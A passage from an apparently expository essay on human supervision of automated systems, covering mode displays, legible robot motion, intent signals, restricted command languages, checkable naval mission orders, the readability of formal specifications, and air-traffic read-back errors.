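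Changing the machine is sometimes better than changing the display. Bredereke and Lankenau applied their approach to Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that its user steers with a joystick while software prevents collisions. When an obstacle lies ahead, the wheelchair automatically switches to an avoidance mode and steers around it. A user who doesn't notice the switch will probably keep the joystick where it was, and the wheelchair would then continue on the wrong heading after passing the obstacle. A warning lamp could have announced the mode, but Rolland's software instead returns to the original heading if the joystick has not moved. The wheelchair therefore does what users expect even if they don't know the mode exists, and they can cross a crowded corridor by just pointing the joystick forward.

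### Models of the person

All these checks need a finite description of the machine, but an aircraft's altitude alone can take any number of values. To study capture, Rushby records only whether the aircraft is near the target altitude, at it, or neither. His model even allows impossible sequences, such as reaching the altitude before getting near it. Since the model's behaviours include all the real ones, finding no mismatch in the model means there is none in the real behaviours. If an impossible sequence causes a false alarm, the analyst can refine the model. Model checkers already routinely handled tens of millions of states at the time. Time is harder to leave out, as the captain's tenth of a second shows, and Heymann and Degani left timed and continuous systems to future research.

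The operator is harder to model than the machine. Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that engineers can model a machine because they design it, but a model of its operator has to account for psychological and social factors that are difficult to formalise. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, doubts that a fully realistic formal model of a person is a reasonable goal. The most detailed models of human thought come from psychology and artificial intelligence, and analysts have to simplify them heavily before a program can search all their states. The simplified versions usually fit only the case they were made for. Mental models also change as people learn and forget, so an accurate description may be wrong within months.

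Rushby doesn't think the method needs a realistic model of the supervisor, because he wants to use it to find poor designs. In a remark that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he says that many automation surprises come from a design so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". The "CLIMB" display fits that description, since any firm expectation is wrong in one of the two modes, and a crude model of the supervisor is enough to find that fault.

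A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the beliefs that the analyst thought to include. As Rushby acknowledges, it also does not show whether the supervisor will pay attention or recall the right mental model under pressure. Bredereke and Lankenau report a related criticism by Hourizi and Johnson, that people tend to notice signs that confirm the mode they already believe in. The methods also check only which information a display contains, not how it looks. The Air Inter autopilot panel would probably have passed, because its letters distinguished the two descent modes, even though they were a third the size of the numerals.

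Drones make these gaps more serious, because few people have long experience of supervising them. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 test flight in which one of the team's own autonomous drones crossed its geofence (the boundary set for its flight), left its route and rose to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The remote pilot, who normally only supervised, had not set what the drone should do on crossing the boundary, had left the throttle above neutral, lost track of where the drone was heading and reacted late. The throttle's position hardly matters in one mode but can make the drone climb in another, so it has to be set correctly in case the pilot needs to take over.

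Chambers and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete formal model of what people will do with such a new kind of machine. They assume that the system has flaws and look for them by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of varied inputs. Each test combines a mission, a flight mode, a stage of the flight and a human action. In one example, the pilot raises the throttle during an automatic take-off and later switches to a mode with less automation. The tests first run entirely in simulation, with software in place of the person. Real people then try a selection of them with simulated drones, which can reveal whether people understand what the drone is doing. Tests that pass this round and a safety review go on to real flights, where glare and physical danger add to the difficulty.

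Fuzzing runs the actual software, including its timing, so it can find faults that a simplified model leaves out. But it tries only some combinations, whereas a model checker tries all the combinations in its model. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more problems than a partial search of the real system. That experience may not carry over to drones and their pilots, where the simplifications are more drastic. Since a model checker can run in seconds on an early design, it makes sense to use it first and reserve tests with people for what the model cannot represent.

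Machine learning also makes the machine harder to describe, though how much harder depends on where the learned component sits. Suppose a neural network on the rescue drone looks for people in the camera images, and ordinary software switches the drone from "search" to "hold over victim" when the network outputs "person detected". The model checker can treat that output as an event that may happen at any moment, just as Rushby let the aircraft reach its altitude at any point in the sequence of events, so the analyst doesn't need to model the network. If the display matches the mode in every possible sequence, it will match however badly the network performs, although the drone may still hold over a jacket that the network has mistaken for a person.

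This no longer works if one network turns images and instructions directly into steering commands. Such a drone may behave as if it were searching or holding, but its software need not have a variable for either, so a mode label would have no reliable source. The supervisor has to judge what the drone is doing largely from how it flies.

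## Showing what the machine is about to do

A supervisor watching a drone fly guesses where it is going. Designers can make her guess more reliable by shaping the drone's movement or by adding an explicit signal, such as a route on a map, a light or a line of text. A mode display alone is not enough, because "search" does not show which bank of the river the drone will search.

### Predictable and legible paths

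*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement that are easy to confuse. A predictable path is the one an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. A legible path lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. If two search sites lie in nearly the same direction, a drone's shortest path to one looks for a long time like the shortest path to the other. Swinging wide would reveal the drone's goal sooner, but the path would be less predictable.

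Whether a supervisor needs a predictable path or a legible one seems to depend on who chose the goal. If she sent the drone to the island, a predictable path is more useful, since any departure from it suggests a fault or a misread order. If the drone itself chose between two sites, she needs a legible path.

A longer account by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, gives the mathematics. It assumes that observers expect the machine to be efficient, so they judge each possible goal by how sensible the path so far would be as a way of getting there:

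P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G).

Here G is a possible goal, S is the starting point and Q is the machine's current position. C is the cost of a path, V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand. Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

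legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A common weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this score and weight, with path length as the cost.

Suppose a drone starts at (0,0) and an observer thinks it is equally likely to be going to A at (−3,4) or B at (3,4). Both are 5 units away. The distance flown so far is the same whichever goal the drone is heading for, so it cancels out and only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight line to B, at (1.5,2), the drone is 2.50 units from B and 4.92 from A. B is then about e^2.42, or 11.3, times as likely as A, so its probability is 0.92.

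| Position | Distance left to B | Distance left to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), 1 unit along the straight line | 4.00 | 4.82 | 0.69 |
| (0.71, 0.71), 1 unit along a wider path | 4.01 | 4.96 | 0.72 |
| (1.5, 2), halfway along the straight line | 2.50 | 4.92 | 0.92 |
| (2, 2), on the wider path | 2.24 | 5.39 | 0.96 |

Between the last two rows, the observer's uncertainty falls from 0.41 to 0.25 bits. Part of that drop comes from flying further, since the straight path would reach a probability of 0.94 after the same distance. The detour through (2,2) makes the route to B only about 1% longer.

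The formula ranks paths better than it measures observers' beliefs. Measuring the same scene in units twice as long changes 0.92 to 0.77, although nothing has changed for the observer. Before trusting the absolute figures, a designer would have to fit the cost function to what real observers expect.

### Tests with observers and supervisors

In the first experiment, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a simulated dot, the hand of a two-armed robot called HERB or a person's hand reaching for one of two nearby objects. The dot or hand took either a direct path or one that bent away from the other object. Some participants drew the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

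The bent path did better on a score that combined speed and correctness (6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5). Participants rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to their expectations on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically small. For HERB, participants did not find the direct path closer to what they expected. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, each imagined a different movement. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. It is hard to make a path predictable when observers disagree about what the robot can do.

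A second experiment tested how far to exaggerate a path. Dragan and Srinivasa capped the path's cost because, with the cost function they used, software that maximises the legibility score can push a path outward without limit. They tried seven caps on a simulated point and analysed 297 responses. Legibility improved up to a moderate cap and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

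*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can use what they infer from a robot's motion, which videos do not show. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. Total task time did not fall significantly, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion gave no advantage because a direct reach was already clear.

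Results are less encouraging in the closest test of supervision, which is a different job from filling orders. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push the arm when it was about to make a mistake. Legible motion had no significant effect on how often they missed a necessary correction or made an unnecessary one. The robot's record mattered more. People missed 11% of necessary corrections when the robot was usually wrong and 3% when it was usually right.

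With ten people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Its task also left little room for one. When the motion was legible or predictable, participants usually intervened with less than a sixth of the path remaining, by which time the goal would have been fairly clear anyway. In half of the planned failures, the robot aimed at a spot near the right hole rather than at a wrong hole, an error that a path designed to distinguish between holes may not reveal.

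### Movement or explicit signals

Explicit signals do better than body movement in the most direct comparison. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them what it would do next, such as turn left or let a pedestrian pass.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
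| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

The test probably favours words. The videos enlarged the text display and had no street noise to drown out the speech, and a phrase like "TURNING LEFT" nearly repeats one of the answers. The researchers also had not optimised the body movements for legibility. Still, people who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7 while being wrong six times out of seven, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that she understands a machine.

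Simple signals are enough for some messages. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) tested a service robot online and in a museum. It found that basic cues worked for system errors, while a combination of explicit signals was clearer for announcing a turn. A turn signal has to convey more than an error light because it must also show where the robot will go.

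Movement has an advantage when the person is already watching the machine and has no attention to spare for a screen. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies systems for people with motor impairments, in which the user steers a robot arm with a joystick while software infers which object they want and helps them reach it. Legible motion shows the user which object the software has inferred. In a simulation with 20 participants and two goals close together, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and 96% or 99% of the time with legible assistance, depending on its strength.

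A remote supervisor often lacks that view. She may see only a symbol on a map or the feed from the drone's camera, where a wide turn is hard to interpret. Drawing the planned route on the map would help her more, without making the drone fly any further.

### Next action, plan or goal

A display can announce the machine's next action, its plan or its goal. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, call these the operational, tactical and strategic levels, and advise against mixing them in one signal. For the rescue drone, they might look like this:

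| Level | Message | What the supervisor could prevent | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Descending to 20 metres" | A descent towards a power line | An obstacle, within seconds |
| Plan | "Outer bank, then island, then home" | A search in the wrong order | A sighting or a low battery |
| Goal | "Find the canoeist below the bridge" | A search of the wrong stretch | A new order |

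A machine should describe what it is about to do at the level of detail that could change the user's decision about whether to intervene. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) imagines a robot that is asked for a cold fizzy drink and heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot has the right goal and the user can see its next action, but she is likely to stop it because she doesn't know it plans to pour a warm drink over ice. The announcement "Getting a drink from the pantry, then adding ice" would prevent this mistake without explaining why the refrigerator has no drinks in it.

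A supervisor may not need to know a drone's exact goal or plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a planning framework in which behaviour can count as legible if it leaves an observer, even one with an imperfect view, with no more than a chosen number of possible goals. If two goals remain, the uncertainty is harmless when the supervisor would let the drone continue to either, but it is a serious problem when one of them is inside a no-fly zone.

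Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, recommend giving operators access to the system's immediate (proximal) and longer-term (distal) intentions. They argue that this could restore operators' sense of control, which automation often weakens. Their case draws on psychological research into how people act together, and they did not test such a display. A feeling of control can be an illusion, as they acknowledge, so a display that increases it does not necessarily make the supervisor better at stopping the actions that should be stopped.

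Li and colleagues likewise offer a framework with scenarios and no measurements of how well people understood the signals. In one scenario, a car projects two routes to the airport onto the road, with the time and cost of each, before the driver chooses. In another, a delivery drone beeps as it descends into a yard. The projected routes give the driver a real choice at the right moment. The beep warns people that a drone is near but doesn't show where it will land, so it remains ambiguous to someone deciding which way to step.

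### Detours, missing goals and changed plans

Legible movement can take longer. On a real robot arm, Liu and colleagues measured an increase from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds per task, or 12%, while the effort users put into steering fell by 27%. That is probably a good trade for someone who finds a joystick tiring, but a worse one for a drone with little battery left. In the simulation, some participants found the strongest setting too assertive. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes software that lets designers adjust how clearly a movement expresses its goal.

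Besides taking extra time, legible motion can be less safe. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a simulated scene, their method moved the path closer to it, because that side made the goal clearer. A drone that did this near a power line would be trading safety for clarity, so any legible path must still stay within firm minimum distances.

A more basic problem is that the formula divides all the probability among the goals on the observer's list. Suppose the drone in the earlier example is flying to a third site, C, at (6,6), which the supervisor doesn't know about. When it reaches (2,2), on the straight line to C, the formula still gives B a probability of 0.96. If she knew about C and thought all three sites equally likely at the start, B would get only 0.47 and C 0.51. The wider path to B would then be slightly less clear than the straight one. She can't tell from movement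 alone that her list is incomplete, but she can from a destination marked on a map.

The machine may also have the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the software was confident but wrong, and they warn that clear, forceful movement could make such an error harder for the user to ignore. But making errors obvious is partly the purpose of the signal, and it helps only if the user can still overpower or stop the arm.

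A change of plan can make an earlier signal false. Suppose the drone flies to (2,2) on its way to B and then turns towards A. According to the formula, B stays the more likely goal until the drone crosses the midline, 40% of the way to A. If the drone had turned at (1.5,2), on the straight path to B, it would have crossed a third of the way to A. The clearer the first signal was, the longer it takes to undo. A person would probably recognise the new goal sooner, because the formula is based only on the drone's position and doesn't include the turn.

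An explicit display that updates at once avoids this lag, but one that doesn't can be wrong for much longer. Li and colleagues warn about stale updates, but their suggestion to save high-level messages for quiet moments could also delay an important correction. If the radio link fails, a map may keep showing a route that the drone has abandoned, and the supervisor cannot tell it from a current one. She also cannot rely on noticing that the drone's movement contradicts the map. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who received conflicting signals were no less confident than people who received none. A safer display would show when each route was last confirmed and remove the route when the link is lost. If a change of route matters to her decision, the drone should announce it early enough for her to object before it turns.

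## Restricted languages and checkable mission orders

Displays and legible movement help the supervisor understand the machine, but the machine also has to understand her orders. Her orders are harder to misread if she gives them in a restricted language, with few words, one meaning for each, and fixed rules for combining them. If software can process the language, it can check an order for some kinds of mistake before the machine acts on it.

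### Orders with fixed slots

A procedural language is a command language with a small fixed vocabulary and strict syntax, like the phraseology pilots and controllers use on the radio. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its guidance that the syntax makes four things clear: the parameter, its value, any qualifier the value needs, and how the receiver acknowledges the message. For example, the supervisor of the rescue drone might say "Height, 40 metres, minimum".

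| Slot | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Height | "40 metres" could be the distance to keep from the power line |
| Value | 40 metres | The drone has no figure to apply |
| Qualifier | Minimum | The drone may fly at exactly 40 metres, or treat 40 as the most it is allowed |
| Acknowledgement | The drone repeats the order | The supervisor can't tell whether the order arrived intact |

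Slots like these would have helped in two of Cushing's aviation cases. In one, "Maintain 280" had a value but no parameter, and the pilot supplied the wrong parameter. In the other, a pilot mistook "two" for "to", which would have been less likely in a language without "to".

EASA expects a procedural language to reduce errors because it leaves less to interpretation and its fixed grammar makes errors easier to spot. Software can detect an empty slot in a command with the form "Height, 40 metres", whereas "keep it up around 40" has no slots to check. However, users have to remember the syntax and all the commands and qualifiers, and they can't converse naturally or rely as much on context. EASA therefore asks designers, in objective HF-16, to make the syntax easy to learn and apply.

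EASA suggests ways of meeting each of its six objectives for natural speech, but none for HF-16. HF-16 also concerns only how easy the language is, and an easy language can still be ambiguous. If "HOLD" meant "hover" in one mode and "keep heading" in another, people could learn the word quickly and keep misusing it.

People can still use words from a restricted vocabulary in their everyday sense. The captain at Santa Ana used "hold" to mean "continue", although the word had only one official meaning in aviation. Software that rejects unlisted words will still accept a listed word that the speaker meant differently. Invented words would avoid this problem but be harder to remember.

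A fixed vocabulary also covers only what its designers foresaw. A firefighter who wants the drone to look under the tree roots on the outer bank may find no command for that, and would then have to leave out the detail or use a command meant for something else.

Gestures can form a restricted language too. EASA recommends using the same gesture for the same meaning and opposite gestures for opposite meanings, such as a finger pointing up for "climb" and down for "descend". The system must also ignore the gestures people make while talking, a problem that doesn't arise with typed commands.

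Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet proposed JSwarm in 2022 as a language for guiding swarms of robots. They modelled its very small grammar on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia that builds its sentences around three core verbs, roughly "come", "go" and "do". This suits a swarm because supervisors often want robots to move towards or away from something. The paper works through an example of shepherding, where some agents steer others as a dog steers sheep. It illustrates what the language can express, but not how quickly people learn it or how often they make mistakes.

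If every manufacturer invents its own command language, a supervisor with three kinds of drone has to use three vocabularies and may confuse them. One proposed common format is C2SIM, a standard for exchanging orders and reports between military command systems, simulations and robots. But a common format does not ensure that the receiving system uses all the information in a message. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver and the autopilot exchanged well-formed messages, but the autopilot did not check the bit that marked a position as invalid.

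### Mission orders that software can check

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, have applied the idea to whole missions. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports on their joint project with the defence company Raytheon. The project mainly concerns vehicles at sea, which may be out of contact for long periods, so their orders must specify in advance what to do when something goes wrong.

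The project's approach grew out of experience with two robot submarines. The first, Phoenix, had a control program that chose its actions by logical reasoning. It performed well at sea in the 1990s, but the researchers realised they could not, in general, prove such a mission correct. Its successor, Aries, followed a fixed diagram of goals, and the researchers could check its missions by going through every possible outcome.

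The current method has three steps, which analysts repeat until the order is ready.

**Representing the order.** Analysts divide the mission into goals and write them in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format with terms close to naval usage. Every goal ends in success, failure or an exception, such as an actual or imminent breach of a constraint, and the order specifies which goal comes next in each case. Software can convert the AVCL order into the command languages of different robots.

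To validate a mission order, a program turns it into short statements such as "Goal 1, has next on success, Goal 2". It combines these with the Mission Execution Ontology, which defines terms such as "mission", "goal", "constraint" and "vehicle" and the relations allowed between them. A second program, a reasoner, works out what follows from all the statements and reports any contradiction. Analysts can also run queries, for example to list every goal that can follow a failure.

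The AUV Workbench, a simulator for unmanned vehicles, runs the mission so that people can watch what the robot would do and look for flaws.

In the simplest of the project's four example missions, a robot goes to help when a sailor falls overboard. The version that the Naval Postgraduate School wrote for the ontology has eight goals.

| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
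| 1. Launch | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2. Go to the sailor's best known position | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3. Search for the sailor | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Go to the pick-up point | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6. Halt for pick-up ("final success state") | – | – | – |
| 7. Halt and deploy a beacon ("final failure state") | – | – | – |
| 8. Halt and await orders ("final exception state") | – | – | – |

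This order has only 29 possible runs, counting every combination of outcomes, so an officer could read them all in an afternoon. A program can check every run of a longer mission. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the project's website, a developer demonstrated such a program in December 2020 that tests every variation of a mission and detects loops.

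### What the checker finds and what it misses

*Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions* (Blais and Brutzman, 2020) describes a check of a more complicated mission, in which robots defend a merchant ship against pirates. The reasoner found two goals that each listed itself as its next step, which the ontology forbids. None of the project's other checks had caught this, and the team has since corrected both goals.

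The sailor mission had a different fault. A query showed that none of its goals had an end condition, although the base ontology has a place for one. Reasoners of this kind treat missing information as unknown, not as false, so an omission may not count as a contradiction, and someone has to think to query for it.

| Mistake in the sailor mission | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A mistyped label breaks the file's format | The syntax check |
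| Goal 4 leads back to Goal 4 after a failure | The reasoner |
| The goals have no end conditions | A query, if someone runs it |
| A failed launch leads to Goal 6 instead of Goal 7 | A person who reads the order or watches the simulation |
| The robot gets in the rescuers' way | The supervisor on the ship |

The fourth mistake would make the robot report success without leaving the ship. It breaks no rule about how goals connect, because Goal 6 is a valid next goal.

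The order includes the phrase "not to interfere with rescue operations" only in a comment. Comments are for human readers, and the reasoner draws no conclusions from them. An officer who approves the order may therefore believe she has set a limit that the software never processes. The risk is moderate here because the ship is close by and the plan lets the supervisor take manual control or order the robot to stand off. She could do neither on a mission out of radio contact.

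The project's stated goal is to validate that orders are "semantically coherent, precise, unambiguous, and without internal contradictions". The reasoner mainly checks for contradictions, and an order can pass that check and still be ambiguous. An order is consistent if it has at least one possible reading, but it is unambiguous only if all its readings require the same action. For example, this version of the sailor mission doesn't specify how long the robot should search before the search counts as a failure. The robot could give up after ten minutes or continue until its battery is nearly empty, and either would be consistent with the order. Brutzman and colleagues recommend adding precise stopping conditions, such as time limits, to AVCL in future work.

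The robot's final report can be ambiguous too. Nine of the 29 runs end in the "final success state", but the robot tracks the sailor to safety in only two of them. In the other seven, it never finds the sailor, loses them or meets an exception, and then reaches the pick-up point without trouble. The label makes sense as a description of the robot's own recovery, but anyone who saw only the label could call off a search for someone still in the water. Using one label for these different outcomes is partial pooling in Lewis's sense, and the reasoner would not flag it. A full log of the goals and their outcomes would remove the ambiguity, as would a separate final state for "sailor not found".

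Writing constraints into the order can still prevent serious errors. In the project's hardest example, an adversary makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signature of a warship. Under one version of the order, the robot is programmed to react at once and attacks the ship. Under the other, it must identify the ship and get human permission before using lethal force, so it raises an alert and starts looking for the real attacker. The researchers wrote both versions, so the example illustrates the design but doesn't test it. The protection also depends on somebody remembering to include the constraint. The website lists as future work queries that would check whether a mission has the constraints it needs. The three mission queries it lists deal only with how the goals connect.

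### Whether people can read a formal order

Software can't tell whether an order matches the commander's intention, so a person has to read and approve it. Formal methods researchers have often assumed that people can do this because each symbol in a formal specification has an exact definition. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that claimed this kind of readability, none of which had tested it on anyone but the authors. They then ran their own test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

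They used signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true of a system and when. In this logic, G means "at all times in the interval" and F means "at some time in the interval". An order to the rescue drone could be

G₍₀,₆₀₎(height ≥ 40) ∧ F₍₀,₆₀₎(distance to bend ≤ 5).

Suppose a formula requires a drone to stay at least 40 metres up for the next 60 seconds and, at some point, to come within 5 metres of the bend, measured along the ground. Each symbol in the formula has only one meaning, but a supervisor might still read it as an order to search the bend. A drone that passes over the bend for an instant and flies away also satisfies the formula, as does one that hits a 45-metre pylon after passing the bend. To judge the formula, she has to consider all the flights it permits, not just the one she has in mind.

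The experiment tested this kind of task with a game of capture the flag on a grid. Sixty-two adults saw the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements. They decided whether every plan that met the specification would win for blue, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. The specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants received $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best scores.

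On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would be expected to give about 50%.

More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A supervisor who checks orders this way will tend to approve those with hidden flaws.

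Translating the symbols into English didn't help measurably, although participants preferred the text version. Experience helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident in their answers, and equally confident in right and wrong ones.

The 45% cannot be applied directly to naval officers. All the participants were new to the task and faced little consequence for approving a bad plan, and real supervisors would know their machines. An order made of eight named goals is also probably easier to follow than temporal logic. But Siu and colleagues point out that their specifications were simple compared with the rules most mobile robots would need.

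Easier tasks have produced better results. In an earlier study, students on a course about the specification language Z recognised its symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. This suggests that the main difficulty is working out what a specification permits, not recognising its symbols.

In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would improve people's judgement. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which was higher than in the original study. Participants who had active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who had neither, so the method is unlikely to explain the higher score. One of the original researchers also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication.

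People who approve a formal order can therefore understand it in different ways, even though it has only one formal meaning. The machine follows that meaning even when the supervisor meant something else, as the Air Inter autopilot may have done with "33". Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the resulting behaviour beside each specification, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. Either seems more promising than another translation of the symbols. A short animation of the drone touching the bend and leaving would show the flaw in the formula above to someone who had never studied logic.

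### From ordinary language to a checked format

Writing formal orders may be even harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, surveyed students and researchers who knew a related temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants made many errors translating English into formulas but tended to do well translating formulas into English. This difficulty makes it appealing to have a language model write the formal orders from the supervisor's ordinary speech.

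In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) built such a system for swarms of simulated robots. It first translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a safety filter can reject the command. A language model then turns the command into a behaviour tree, a structure of actions and conditions with rules for which to try next. The model may use only actions and conditions from a fixed list. A parser, an ordinary program rather than a learned model, checks the tree's format and rejects the tree if it contains anything not on the list.

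Majeed and Majid compared eleven small open models and further trained one of the best, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. They tested it on 50 new commands, with up to two worked examples in the prompt.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Trees accepted before training | Trees accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

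These figures measure how often the model produced a tree in the right format. Today's best models are far larger and would probably make fewer formatting errors. But as Majeed and Majid acknowledge, a tree that passes the parser may still not do what the user wanted. They also measured how closely each tree's wording resembled a reference answer, but this can't establish whether the tree does what the user wanted, since two differently written trees may produce the same behaviour. They did not test the safety filter separately.

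One of their test commands shows how the parser can miss an ambiguity: "Check whether the path is clear and form a line at the center." If the path is blocked, it is unclear whether the robots should wait or form the line anyway and report the obstacle. A tree for either reading could use only permitted actions in a valid format. The robots would carry out whichever tree the language model wrote, so the model would choose the reading instead of the robots. The first translation step may make a similar choice even earlier, before any check.

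*VernaCopter* (2024) describes a planner that translates ordinary language into signal temporal logic before planning a robot's path. The planner was more consistent and reliable than one that worked from natural language alone, which the paper attributes to reduced ambiguity. The prototype can be overcautious, and some of its specifications may be impossible to satisfy. An impossible specification is fairly easy to notice because the planner can't find a path, but one that is possible and wrong is harder to notice because it still produces a normal-looking path.

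The supervisor could inspect the formula or the tree before the machine acts, but the Lincoln Laboratory results suggest that she would approve many wrong ones. A simulation would help if it included a case where the two readings lead to different behavior. If the path is clear in the simulation, both trees produce the same line, and she has no reason to suspect a second reading of her command.

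## Orders in ordinary language, clarifying questions and repair

A supervisor in a hurry will often say "hold it there a second", even if the manual prescribes a different phrase. Some designs accept ordinary language like this and rely on dialogue to catch misreadings. The receiver repeats the order, asks about it, or notices a mistake afterwards and corrects it. These exchanges add messages, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent more trouble than they cause.

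### Read-back

In a read-back, the receiver repeats an order so that the sender can catch any misunderstanding. Pilots read back controllers' instructions over the radio, and controllers listen for mistakes. The method fails when a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly and the controller doesn't notice.

Researchers have used tapes of routine radio traffic to measure how often each failure happens. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours from eight American centres that guide aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covers ten airport towers. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours from a single centre.

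| Study | Orders | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs that controllers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route, 1993 | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, towers, 1994 | 8,444 | 19 (0.23%) | 7 (37%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route, 2017 | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |

Controllers missed 12 of the 55 wrong read-backs in the three studies, or about one error in every 1,100 orders. The percentages in the last column are based on very few cases, but they suggest that controllers miss a sizable share of errors when nearly every read-back is correct.

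Long orders cause more errors. In the 1993 study, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 1.4% when an order contained four pieces of information instead of three. Orders with five or more pieces made up 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. Cardosi suggests that two short transmissions may work better than one long one. Some pilots answer only "roger", which gives the controller nothing to check.

Error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an error. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, judged about 71% of pilots' responses faulty, but most of these only left something out. Just 4.0% contained wrong or transposed items. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite a study of approach control in which the error rate was 6% and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected.

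Controllers probably leave many incomplete read-backs uncorrected because the omissions are harmless. Chen and colleagues describe a ground controller at Kennedy airport in New York who told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway. The pilot read back the taxiway but not the direction, and the controller didn't correct him. Turning right was probably the only sensible way to the runway, so leaving out the direction created no real ambiguity. Chen and colleagues also estimate that a missed read-back error at a tower leads to an aircraft entering a runway without authorisation only about once in 163,000 cases.

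Software could also check read-backs. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a language model to compare orders with read-backs. On partly artificial data, it classified 91% of exchanges correctly and corrected 97% of the faulty read-backs. In service, false alarms would be a problem because real errors are rare. If such a system flagged 5% of correct read-backs and 0.77% of all read-backs were wrong, controllers would get more than six false alarms for every real error.

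A literal read-back checks only the words. If a drone answers "HOLD" with "HOLD", the supervisor knows that the word arrived but not whether the drone will hover or keep its heading. "Hovering here" would tell her. Confirming the meaning matters even more for typed orders, which normally arrive intact. Lennertz and colleagues expect text links between controllers and pilots to eliminate read-back errors, but they note that a pilot can still misread the text.

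### EASA's objectives for spoken language

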